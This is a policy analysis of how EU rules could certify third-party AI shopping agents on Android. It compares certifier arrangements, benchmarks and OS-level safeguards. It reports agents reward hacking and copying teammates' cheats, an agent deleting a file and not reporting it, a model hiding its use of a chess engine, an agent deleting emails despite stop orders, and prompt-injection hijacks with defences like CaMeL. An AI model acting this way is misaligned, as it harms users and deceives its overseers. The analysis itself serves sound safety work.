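Agents' behavior may also change without an update, because of what they see while working. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work on tasks with automatic checks. Agents that seldom cheated when alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new task with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. This matters little for a shopping agent that works alone and starts fresh each time. But if the firm lets its agents share notes on how to get past awkward checkout pages, a certifier should test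 them with the notes they will use.

Fully retesting an agent after every change would be unworkable. A firm that updated its agent every two weeks would always be waiting for a certificate on a version it had already replaced. Delaying security fixes would also be dangerous. Google repaired Gemini's notification flaw with changes on its servers, and a compulsory four-week wait would have left users exposed for longer.

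The certifier could match the retest to the change. After an edit to the agent's instructions, it could run 300 secret tasks automatically on 20 virtual phones. This would take little more than an hour and would probably detect any jump in the failure rate to well above 1%. A new model would need the full test and the attack team, ideally on a preview version before release. The firm could release urgent fixes at once and have them tested afterwards. It would have to log every change, and the certifier could repeat a few secret tasks each month to catch unreported changes.

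### Gemini as the measure of a safe agent

The parity rule protects rivals from a test designed to keep them out, but it would be a poor safety standard by itself because it would admit any agent no worse than Google's.

Gray Swan's tracker shows how much the choice of Google model could matter. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. It gives the share of runs with cheating for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for both ends of the range.

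| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

"No worse than Gemini" has no fixed meaning as a standard. An agent that cheated as often as Claude Opus 5 would fail if the standard were Gemini 4 Neon, but every model in the table would pass if it were Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google might use a small, cheap model for simple requests and a stronger one for difficult tasks, so the terms would have to specify both the version and the tasks. The standard would also change whenever Google released a new model, so a rival that passed in May might fail in September without having changed.

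Small differences in the table are uncertain. Faisal reports that each variant of a scenario ran only five times, and gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. The top of that range is close to Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%, which is itself an estimate. The gap between 8.0% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

The ranking also depends on which risk is tested. The latest Gemini models did well against indirect prompt injection, according to Faisal, whereas attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL worked 94.3% of the time, apparently counting any success within 15 attempts. If Google chose the tests, it could emphasise prompt injection and leave out cheating, which would favour Gemini even though the same standard applied to everyone. The terms should cover each kind of failure separately, because a good average could hide a dangerous weakness.

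A cheating rate is some evidence about harm to users. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. An agent that does this might also cancel a user's other orders to stay within a budget. But the benchmark only counts runs with cheating. It doesn't measure users' losses, honest mistakes or favouritism towards paying shops. It also tests models, whereas a certifier would test a finished product with its own instructions and safeguards. Gemini on Android, for example, might cheat more or less than the model behind it.

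What counts as cheating can depend on how the task is worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra model to show its own chess ability while a chess engine was available. The model used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When the instructions defined "own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. Five games are too few to rule out a rate as high as 45%, but even that would be a large drop. Some apparent cheating may therefore come from vague instructions. This is only partly reassuring, because people often give their shopping agents vague instructions.

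User complaints suggest that cheating, or reward hacking, is a small part of the problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. Reward hacking appears in 6.0% of them, overeagerness in 43.4%, and destructive actions in 17.2%, and a report can fall into several categories. About a fifth of the reports describe significant or severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come mostly from sites that programmers use, so the shares may be quite different for people who use agents to buy groceries. The reports still suggest that a certifier should spend much of its time testing whether agents do more than the user asked.

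A better standard would combine parity with a fixed minimum. The certification terms could set a maximum failure rate for each kind of harm, and Gemini would take the same secret tests as its rivals, with published results. If Gemini failed and Google responded by withdrawing screen automation from it, Google's duty to share the feature could lapse, and rivals that had passed might lose access too. The terms could reduce that risk by giving Google a short period to fix Gemini while certified rivals kept working.

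## Who certifies: the platform, an independent body or a public authority

Even a good test can produce a wrong result if whoever runs it gains from a particular outcome. Google gains if a rival to Gemini fails, while a laboratory paid by the rival gains if the rival passes, because the rival may then hire it to test its next product. A public authority has neither motive, but it may have no staff who know how to attack an agent. Other sectors have tried all three arrangements and made some expensive mistakes.

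### Three arrangements and the mixture in the Android order

| | Host | Independent body | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | The host | A standards body, an industry group or the host | Lawmakers and the authority |
| Who tests | The host's staff | The certifier or a laboratory it hires | The authority or laboratories it approves |
| Who pays | The host, or applicants through a fee | Usually the applicant | Taxpayers, or applicants through a fee |
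| Who can refuse | The host | The certifier | The authority |
| Who checks the certifier | A regulator or court, usually after a complaint | An accreditor | Courts and public auditors |

Most real schemes mix these columns. Under the Android order, Google writes the criteria, certifies agents itself and approves the outside certifiers. Wolters Kluwer calls this arrangement "enforced self-regulation", a term the criminologist John Braithwaite introduced in 1982. In Braithwaite's version, a company drafts its own rules and a public agency must approve them before enforcing them. The Android order appears not to require this approval, since the Commission describes only a consultation about Google's terms.

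In most European product certification, the accreditor is a public or non-profit body. EU law gives each member state a single national accreditation body, which may not sell the services it oversees. It checks that a certifier has competent staff, sound methods and no stake in the outcome, and it regularly observes the certifier's work. Accreditation bodies from other countries examine the national body. Google would have the same role for Android agents, but it also sells an agent of its own.

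The obvious fix is to require Google to accept any certifier that a national accreditation body has approved for the purpose. But an accreditation body needs a standard to hold certifiers to, and existing standards contain little about agents. Someone would have to write one that covers agents in more detail before applications open in May 2027.

The cost of certification could also lead applicants to choose Google as their assessor. Since the European Commission rules out commercial requirements, Google probably cannot charge the shopping firm for an assessment, but an outside laboratory will charge. If the fee were €30,000, a firm with two engineers would have a strong reason to let Google, its largest competitor, inspect its agent instead.

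### Google's case for keeping the final word

Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that Google and phone makers must control the approval, suspension and revocation of certificates. They say these companies have the best intelligence about threats, are directly accountable to users, and have system-level telemetry, the technical data that phones send back about how software behaves. They call a qualification process without strong enforcement by the platform "mere security theater".

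Platforms' best argument for certifying agents themselves is their telemetry. A laboratory sees an agent do a few thousand test tasks, while the host might notice that a certified agent has started opening banking apps at night on thousands of phones, which a laboratory could not see. But the host has no such data about an agent that nobody uses yet. When the shopping firm first applies, Google knows about attacks on other software, and it could pass that knowledge to a certifier as test cases. Telemetry is therefore a good reason to give the host a role in stopping an agent that misbehaves, but a weaker reason to let it decide which agents get in.

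Accountability has a similar limit. Google has an incentive to keep dangerous agents out, but it has much less to fear from refusing a safe one, because few people will hear about it. Suppose that admitting the shopping agent carries a 1% risk of an incident costing Google €10 million, which is an expected cost of €100,000. If Google also expects to lose €2 million of business to the agent, refusing it is worth €2.1 million to Google, and only about 5% of that relates to safety. This calculation might influence the managers who decide how many reviewers to hire, even if the reviewers never think in these terms.

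At least five of the twelve specialists who signed the August post work for companies that could become certifiers: DEKRA, Applus+ Laboratories, SGS, NCC Group and TrustCB. TrustCB already certifies products under EUCC, the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme. The post also lists it as a notified body for the Cyber Resilience Act, meaning a member state has authorised it to assess products under that law.

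These companies would need Google's approval to certify agents. That gives them a reason not to contradict Google in public and, later, not to certify an agent that Google dislikes. Nothing suggests that this influenced the signatories, but any laboratory that wanted the business would face the same pressure, whatever it thought of the order.

### Open banking gives the decision to a regulator

The EU already makes banks open sensitive systems to their competitors. Its second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since January 2018, lets outside apps read a customer's bank account data or start payments from the account. If the shopping firm wanted to pay supermarkets this way, it would apply to a national financial regulator for a licence. The regulator examines the firm's management, security and finances, and has three months to decide once the application is complete. A firm that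 starts payments needs at least €50,000 in capital. The licence is valid throughout the EU.

The bank has no part in that decision. Jokinen, in a university thesis on the directive, explains that banks must give every authorised provider access to a customer's account information once the customer explicitly consents. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015) also requires banks to treat those providers' data requests without discrimination, except for objective reasons.

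The European Banking Authority (EBA) notes in its guidance that a bank can still turn a licensed provider away, but only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. The bank has to report the refusal to the regulator, which assesses the case. A bank that suspects a competitor can therefore protect its customers immediately, but has to defend its evidence to a regulator that competes with neither company.

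Banks also made access difficult without refusing it. Projective Group's *Breakthrough in the European payments landscape*, a consultancy's account of the planned reform, describes cumbersome authentication, poor data formats and connections that differ from bank to bank. Many customers will give up if a bank makes them log in three times. The European Parliament (2024) reports that countries implemented and enforced the directive differently, which affected competition between providers. A licence that is valid everywhere also gives a weak applicant a reason to apply wherever supervision is lightest.

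The EU is now tightening the rules. According to PwC Legal, the new rules will require dedicated interfaces and data parity, and will list prohibited obstacles. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors approved the agreed package on 22 April 2026, more than eight years after the original rules became applicable.

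The division of roles would suit agents well. Google could object to the shopping firm's agent on stated grounds, with evidence, and a public body would decide whether the objection was justified. The licence itself would be less useful. A bank's interface limits even a careless provider to a short list of operations, whereas screen automation lets an agent do almost anything its user could do in an app. A licence would show that a real company with some financial backing runs the agent, but a separate test would be needed to show how the agent reacts to text planted in a product page.

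It is also unclear which authority would do the licensing. Financial regulators existed long before open banking, but no European body has an established practice of admitting agents to phones. Năsulea and Năsulea cite Apple's complaint that cybersecurity agencies were "nowhere to be found" in discussions of key interoperability decisions under the DMA. Apple has an interest in saying so, but an authority with no earlier experience of the subject would struggle to decide the shopping firm's application in four weeks.

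### American health records leave the choice to the patient

The United States went much further in limiting what a data holder may check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and a federal rule of 2020, a patient can have a hospital send their medical records to an app of their choice. The app's developer registers with the company that supplies the hospital's records software. That company may take up to ten business days to verify the developer's identity, using an objective process that is the same for every developer. It then has five business days to switch the app on.

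The hospital may warn the patient about the app's privacy practices if the warning is accurate and fair. It generally can't refuse the app because it dislikes those practices, though it can refuse an app that endangers the hospital's own systems. The Commission's 2025 reading of the integrity exception is close to this and also leaves many harms for other laws to address.

In the American case, the other laws had a large gap. HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, binds hospitals and insurers but usually does not cover an app that a patient has chosen. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital records software, correctly warned about this before the rule was final. Its warning was as self-interested as Google's, because Epic stood to lose some control over the data in its systems.

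Health apps have misused data that users entrusted to them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, settled a case against Flo, a period-tracking app with more than 100 million users. The FTC alleged that Flo had promised to keep health details private and then shared them with companies including Facebook and Google. Flo got its data from users rather than hospitals, but an app with hospital records could share them in the same way.

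The Android order comes closest to the American model in its treatment of ambient data, where it relies on consent instead of certification. Consent is an even weaker safeguard for ambient data than for patient records. A patient who sends a record to an app at least knows whose record it is, but a live microphone also picks up people who haven't consented.

### Gmail's outside security assessments

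Google already runs a scheme much like the one it wants for agents. In July 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that employees of some email app companies had read Gmail users' messages. From 2019 Google required a yearly outside security assessment for apps that read Gmail and send the data through their own servers. Google sets the requirements, approves the assessors and decides whether the app keeps its access. The developer chooses and pays one of the approved assessors.

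The scheme's first problem was its price. Google expected an assessment to cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more, which is a small expense for a company like Microsoft but a year's profit for many small developers. IFTTT, a service that links apps, dropped most of its Gmail functions in 2019 because keeping them would have required major changes. Google later introduced cheaper, standardised assessments with lighter checks for less risky apps. A certification scheme for agents could offer such tiers from the start, before small firms leave.

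Apps that keep the email on the user's device don't need the assessment. This exemption is worth copying because it rewards a safer design. If the shopping firm used a model on the phone to read the shopping list and sent only product names to its servers, its data-handling test could be shorter. It would still need the full test of what its agent buys.

A Gmail assessment mostly examines whether outsiders could break into the developer's systems. A company with secure servers could still use the emails in ways its customers would hate, and the 2018 reports were about employees with authorised access. The scheme has also given some laboratories a long commercial relationship with Google. Leviathan Security Group, one of the first two assessors Google selected, is among the companies whose executives signed the August post.

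### A shared registry for data transfers

The shopping firm may eventually want access to several hosts, each with its own questionnaire. Companies that receive people's data from large platforms already have this problem. The DMA lets users send their data from a gatekeeper to another service, and each gatekeeper wants to know which company is requesting it. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that Apple, Google and Meta helped to found, has built a shared trust registry. A company answers one set of questions about its identity, privacy and security, and participating platforms can rely on the result.

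If a full test of an agent costs €30,000 and three hosts accept the same certificate, the applicant saves €60,000 and the time two more applications would have taken. Each host would still have to test what is specific to its own system, such as which settings the agent can reach.

The registry is too new to have a record of failures, but it has two foreseeable weaknesses. The platforms that rely on its judgements also helped to set it up, so a rejected company may doubt its independence. A mistaken refusal could also shut a company out of the markets of all the platforms that rely on the registry, rather than just one.

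### Web certificates, DigiNotar and the EU's approved certifiers

Browsers have depended on outside certifiers for about thirty years. When someone opens their bank's website, the site presents a certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority, confirming that it controls the address. The website's owner chooses and pays the authority, and the authority pays an outside auditor to check its work. The browser's maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. Because any authority on the list can vouch for almost any website, one careless authority puts everybody at risk.

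In the summer of 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a careless Dutch certificate authority, to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not tell the browser makers or the public. It had passed its audits, yet Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found outdated software, a weak administrator password and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined.

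The attack was discovered because Google's Chrome browser had its own list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's websites, and it showed a user in Iran a warning. This supports Google's argument about telemetry, since a host caught what the auditors had missed. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its online services and had to replace them quickly.

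Google's engineers later developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that don't appear in such logs. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can find a certificate for its address that it never requested. A similar log for agents could show each certified version, who certified it and which tests it passed. Outsiders could then see whether one certifier approved every applicant, or whether a provider was running a version that nobody had tested.

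Europeans have also disagreed over whether the host may refuse a certifier that governments approve. In 2021 the Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities approved by EU member states. Hundreds of security researchers objected in a 2023 open letter, fearing that a government could use an approved authority to spy on web traffic and that browser makers would no longer be free to remove that authority. Supporters of the proposal did not want a few mostly American companies to decide which European certifiers to trust.

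The final law, adopted in 2024, requires browsers to recognise the certificates and display the website owner's identity. A browser maker may take precautions if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach, but it must notify the authorities. The national supervisor then investigates and, if it finds no reason to withdraw the certificate's approved status, can ask the browser maker to end the precautions. Much like the banking directive, the law lets the host act at once on evidence but leaves the final decision to a public body.

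### Pollution auditors who stopped answering to factories

The precedents show how certifiers can fail, but not how much their incentives contribute to those failures. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of incentives directly. Since 1996, a court had required heavily polluting factories there to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the state regulator.

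The rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who lied. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

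In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit arrangement for about half of 473 factories, selected at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

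| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from a pool and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The first row covers all the pollutants, and the others cover particulate matter from boiler chimneys. "Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% did in the re-checks. The new arrangement removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some false reporting clearly continued, since auditors still placed far more factories just under the limit than the re-checks did.

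Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under one arrangement with its reports under the other. So the improvement came from the same auditors telling the truth more often when it no longer lost them customers, rather than from hiring more honest people. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

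The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, a factory could still bribe a better-paid auditor. Even if audits were re-checked, auditors known for leniency would still win business unless they were assigned by lot. A scheme that adopted only the cheapest part might therefore achieve much less than the 80%.

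### A privacy seal that attracted worse websites

TRUSTe sold a seal certifying that a website respected its visitors' privacy. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The data appear in an earlier conference paper, Edelman (2009), *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, which covered about half a million popular websites.

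To judge the sites, Edelman used results from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software gave a fresh email address to each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
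| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is useful to visitors only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal (874 of 516,183), compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to be untrustworthy.

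His explanation is adverse selection. An untrustworthy site gains more from a seal than a shop people already trust, so if the seal is easy to get, untrustworthy sites will want it most. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, charged them up to $7,999 a year, and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. Its competitor, BBBOnLine, charged up to $7,000 but evaluated applicants in more detail. The sites BBBOnLine certified look better than average, though three failures among 287 are too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

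The comparison suggests that a certifier paid by applicants can still be reliable if it actually checks them. It also shows that thorough checks can limit how many applicants a certifier handles. BBBOnLine, which had fewer customers than TRUSTe, had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applications. It later closed the scheme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, they don't refute Edelman's study, because a site can rewrite its privacy policy and still send junk mail. TRUSTe's rules at the time did not restrict spyware or the amount of email, so some of the sites that failed SiteAdvisor's tests may have kept every promise the seal covered, though visitors presumably thought it covered more.

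According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe settled with the agency for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. That is less than $200 per missed review, probably less than the reviews would have cost.

### Choosing, paying and checking an agent's certifier

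TRUSTe's seal was voluntary, but any provider that wants screen automation on Android will need a certificate, unless users can bypass certification. Good providers will therefore apply along with bad ones, which removes much of the adverse selection that Edelman found. Adverse selection returns if applicants can choose their certifier. Suppose that ten agents are unsafe, and that a strict certifier catches 80% of them and a lenient one 20%. If all ten go to the lenient certifier, eight get through. If a lottery sends five to each, five get through, one past the strict certifier and four past the lenient one. If re-checks also bring the lenient certifier up to the strict one's standard, only two get through.

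A provider refused by one certifier should not be able to keep applying to others until one approves its agent. If an unsafe agent has a 30% chance of passing at any one certifier, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five. Certifiers therefore need to see each other's refusals, and a provider should have to show what it has changed before it applies again.

Certifiers could draw their fees from a common pool, as in Gujarat. With 40 applications a year at €30,000 each, and a full-cost re-check of every fifth one, the pool would need €1.44 million a year. If hosts and agent providers had 300 million users between them and contributed in proportion to their user numbers, they would pay about half a cent per user a year. The shopping firm, with its 2 million users, would pay €9,600 instead of €30,000. The certifier's fee would also have to cover the cost of a proper test, because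 a laboratory that loses money on careful assessments will soon do fewer of them.

Re-checking a fifth of the results would deter carelessness. A certifier that issued ten certificates without doing the work would have an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. In Gujarat, the chimney was still there to re-test ten days later, but an AI agent may have been updated by the time of a re-check, so providers would have to keep the exact version that the certifier tested available for some months.

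Certifiers would also face different pressures from the auditors in Gujarat, where everyone who could influence an auditor wanted a clean report. An agent's provider wants a pass, but Google, which approves the certifiers, might prefer a failure. If the scheme re-checked only certificates, a certifier could protect itself by refusing doubtful cases. The scheme should therefore re-check refusals too, and treat refusing a safe agent as the same kind of mistake as certifying an unsafe one. Someone other than Google should also approve and dismiss the certifiers, or the shopping firm will have reason to doubt that its assessor is impartial.

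A shortage of certifiers may be the hardest problem. Gujarat's experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, while Europe may have only a handful of laboratories able to attack agents competently by May 2027. A lottery among three laboratories does little, especially if one must withdraw because it already advises the applicant. An accreditor would also hesitate to dismiss one of only three, much as the Dutch government could not stop relying on DigiNotar's certificates overnight.

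A public authority could fill part of that gap by doing the re-checks, which need fewer staff than a full certification service. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can employ people who know how to test advanced AI models, even if its tests sometimes go wrong. The authority would need a numerical pass mark for the re-checks, which "adequately hardened" does not provide. Auditors in Gujarat could be caught lying because the law limited particulates to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air.

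Google's draft terms, due in February, could adopt several of these rules without any change to the order. The shopping firm could still choose between Google and an outside certifier, as the order allows, and a lottery could pick the outside certifier. Having someone other than Google approve certifiers would be harder, since the order gives Google that role. The Commission would probably have to reopen the decision, unless Google agreed to approve every laboratory that a national accreditor had found competent.

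## Limits the operating system can enforce while an agent runs

A certifier has less to prove if the operating system can stop an agent's worst actions. By the rule of three, it takes 3 million clean test runs to show that the shopping agent pays a fraudster in fewer than one in a million tasks. If the host blocks 99% of such payments, the agent meets the same target by attempting them in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, which takes 30,000 clean runs to show. Another 300 clean trials would show that the block works at least 99% of the time, and the host could run those once for all agents. This reduction in testing depends on the block and the agent failing independently, which they don't when an attacker who knows a way past the block writes it into the planted text.

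The limit also has to be outside the agent's language model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to "confirm before acting". It began deleting emails from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. According to Apple, the agent had lost its original instructions. A block in the email app would have worked whether or not the agent still had them.

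### Permissions for one task

Android's permissions are becoming narrower. Users can now share single contacts instead of the whole list and grant an app temporary access to their location, according to Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* (2026). If the shopping agent has to send a present to the user's sister, the user can give it her address without exposing everyone else's. Apps that can read text messages must wait three hours before seeing one-time login codes, because malicious apps steal those codes to get into accounts.

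Screen automation could undo some of this. An agent that has to wait three hours for a login code could open the messaging app and read the code off the screen. So the host also has to limit which apps the agent can operate.

Google sets such limits for its own agent, Gemini. It automates tasks only in approved apps and only when the user asks, according to heise's *Google introduces Gemini Intelligence for Android*. Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini’s Agentic Browsing* reports that in the Chrome browser, Google restricts Gemini to websites relevant to the task, some of which it may read but not act on. For a grocery order, a phone could let the agent read the list app, operate the supermarket's app and open nothing else. Text planted in a product description could still cause the model to look for the user's bank statements, but the operating system would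 block it from opening the banking app.

Someone has to choose the right apps for each request, which is hard. If the user's partner has sent a late addition to the list by message, the agent also needs the messaging app. Google acknowledges in a paper on agent security that restrictions in ordinary software lack the context a versatile agent needs and can "overly restrict utility". It adds that a model's judgement is not enough either, because attackers can manipulate it.

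### Structured actions and control of the screen

App Functions are Android's system for structured integration. An app's developer describes each action and the information it needs, and Android adds these descriptions to an index on the phone. An agent with the right permission can search the index, choose an action and supply that information. In an example from Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a user asks for the ingredients of a recipe in Lisa's email. The agent calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients, and calls the list app's function to add them.

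This is a much safer design than free control of the screen. A supermarket could offer actions for searching its products and adding them to the basket, but none for changing the delivery address. A hijacked agent could add unwanted items to the basket but couldn't send the order to a stranger. The supermarket could also reject an order for twelve cartons of oat milk from someone who always buys two. The agent also would never see the rest of the screen.

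Structured actions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they don't prevent prompt injection, since Lisa's email could contain planted instructions as well as a recipe.

The host also has to know which actions are dangerous, which may not be clear from their names. Yan had a language model use developers' descriptions to sort 120 tools for agents by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. If a user had banned a category, the model's mistakes would have let through 14% of the tools in it. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rate for ordinary ones is probably lower. But a malicious developer would try to deceive the model, which nobody did in this test.

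The main weakness of structured actions is that app developers have to build them. InfoQ (2026) describes screen automation as Google's fallback for apps that don't offer any, and in May 2026 App Functions worked with Gemini only in a private preview. A supermarket that would rather show customers its own offers may never provide structured actions. A host that limited rival agents to structured actions would therefore shut those rivals out of most apps, while its own agent could still use the screen. A fairer rule would let every agent, including the host's, use the screen only where no structured action exists.

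### A separate window, and apps that refuse

Running screen automation in a separate virtual window lets the agent work on the grocery order while the user checks a bank balance on the main screen, and the operating system can keep the balance out of the images it sends the agent. The window also makes the agent easier to stop. Gemini's users can follow a task through notifications or a live view and take over at any point (Google, 2026).

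But few people will watch the live view while an agent takes 40 steps through a supermarket's app, because a background task is meant to let the user do something else. The view is useful for someone who already suspects a problem, but it is a poor way to discover one.

An app could also block agents from operating it at all. The European Commission says app developers choose which structured actions to offer and which stored data to share, but it mentions no such choice for screen automation. Android apps can already mark a screen as secure, which keeps it out of screenshots. A bank would have good reason to hide its payment page from agents in the same way.

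A supermarket might use the same option to protect its advertising, much as Amazon wants to decide which agents may use its store. If enough large apps did this, agents would gain little from the right to screen automation. The host could limit the option to sensitive screens, such as those for passwords and bank transfers. It should at least apply the option equally to all agents, because an app that allowed Gemini and blocked all other agents would restore the advantage that the order is meant to remove.

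### Confirmation before a payment or deletion

Google says it designed Gemini to alert users before a sensitive step such as a purchase. But a confirmation written by the agent is only as trustworthy as the agent. The SafeBreach researcher who hijacked Gemini in 2025 did it partly by making a reply to a harmless question count as consent to something else. The operating system, not the agent, should therefore display the confirmation request, taking the shop, total and address from the supermarket's app rather than the agent's summary.

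That is easy with a structured action called "place order" and hard with screen automation, where the operating system detects only a tap at a point on the screen. It would have to identify the button, which might be labelled "Buy now", "Continue" or "Done". For online payments, the customer's bank often provides another check by asking for approval. Deletions have no such outside check, and for those a delay may work better than asking the user, because an app that keeps deleted files for 30 days lets the user undo a mistake that nobody noticed at the time.

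The grocery order shows how unevenly these limits work:

| Limit | Text planted by a stranger | Provider favours brands that pay it | Agent's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the list and supermarket apps are open | Agent can't reach email or the bank | Agent can't switch shops but can pick a dearer brand | Agent can't stray into other apps |
| Structured actions only | Agent can't change the address | No effect | Supermarket can reject twelve cartons |
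| Separate window | Agent can't see the user's main screen | No effect | User can take over, if watching |
| Confirmation by the operating system | User sees a €200 gift card in the basket | User sees an ordinary basket | User sees twelve cartons |

The operating system's limits do little to stop an agent from favouring sponsored products. If a user asks for oat milk and the agent buys a sponsored one, the purchase matches the request, and no operating system can determine that a different product would have been a better choice. A certifier that can rely on these limits to contain hijacking should therefore use the time saved to compare what the agent buys with what its users wanted.

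### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Some defences limit what planted text can influence inside the agent. In Chrome, a second Gemini model checks each action against the user's goal before it happens. This model receives only a description of the proposed action, not the web page, so text on the page cannot mislead it directly. According to daily.dev, Chrome also scans for injected instructions and constantly tests its own defences with automated attacks.

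CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, makes the separation stricter. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but can't use tools and can only return values the program needs, such as a price. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and refuses any step that breaks a security policy. Text in a product description therefore can't add a step to the program, such as emailing the user's address book, though it can still supply a false price.

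On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by a system without the defence. That loss seems reasonable for an agent with access to a bank account, but it may be less acceptable to users who only want help buying groceries.

Planning ahead reduces performance much more for agents that operate a screen, because the next step usually depends on what the last tap brought up. Foerster and colleagues adapted the idea to such agents in early 2026, using a planner that writes out the whole task in advance, including alternative branches for what might appear on the screen. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks. Attackers could still send the agent down the wrong branch by altering what was on the screen.

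Losses of this size make the parity rule matter again. If Google required such a defence from rivals but not from Gemini, the shopping agent might be safer than Gemini and still lose its users, because it would fail at tasks Gemini could finish.

### Apple's trusted agent

The trusted agent that Apple proposed in its May 2026 response to the draft Android order would carry out the sensitive steps itself. The shopping agent would ask it, in ordinary language, to put two cartons of oat milk in the basket, and the trusted agent would open the supermarket's app, add them and report back. Apple first put the idea to the EU in November 2025, according to a report that Gruber (2026) quotes on Daring Fireball.

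The security case is strong. The shopping firm would never receive pictures of the screen, so it couldn't leak them. The trusted agent could hide sensitive screens, return only the data the request needed, check each action and ask the user to confirm the risky ones. These protections would apply even if the firm were careless or dishonest, so a certifier would need to know much less about the firm. Apple adds that developers wouldn't have to turn a model's output into reliable actions themselves.

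But the trusted agent would also have to read the supermarket's pages, and it would presumably contain a language model that text planted in them could mislead. A flaw in it would expose the users of every rival at once. However, testers could concentrate on a single component, and fixing a flaw there would protect all of those users.

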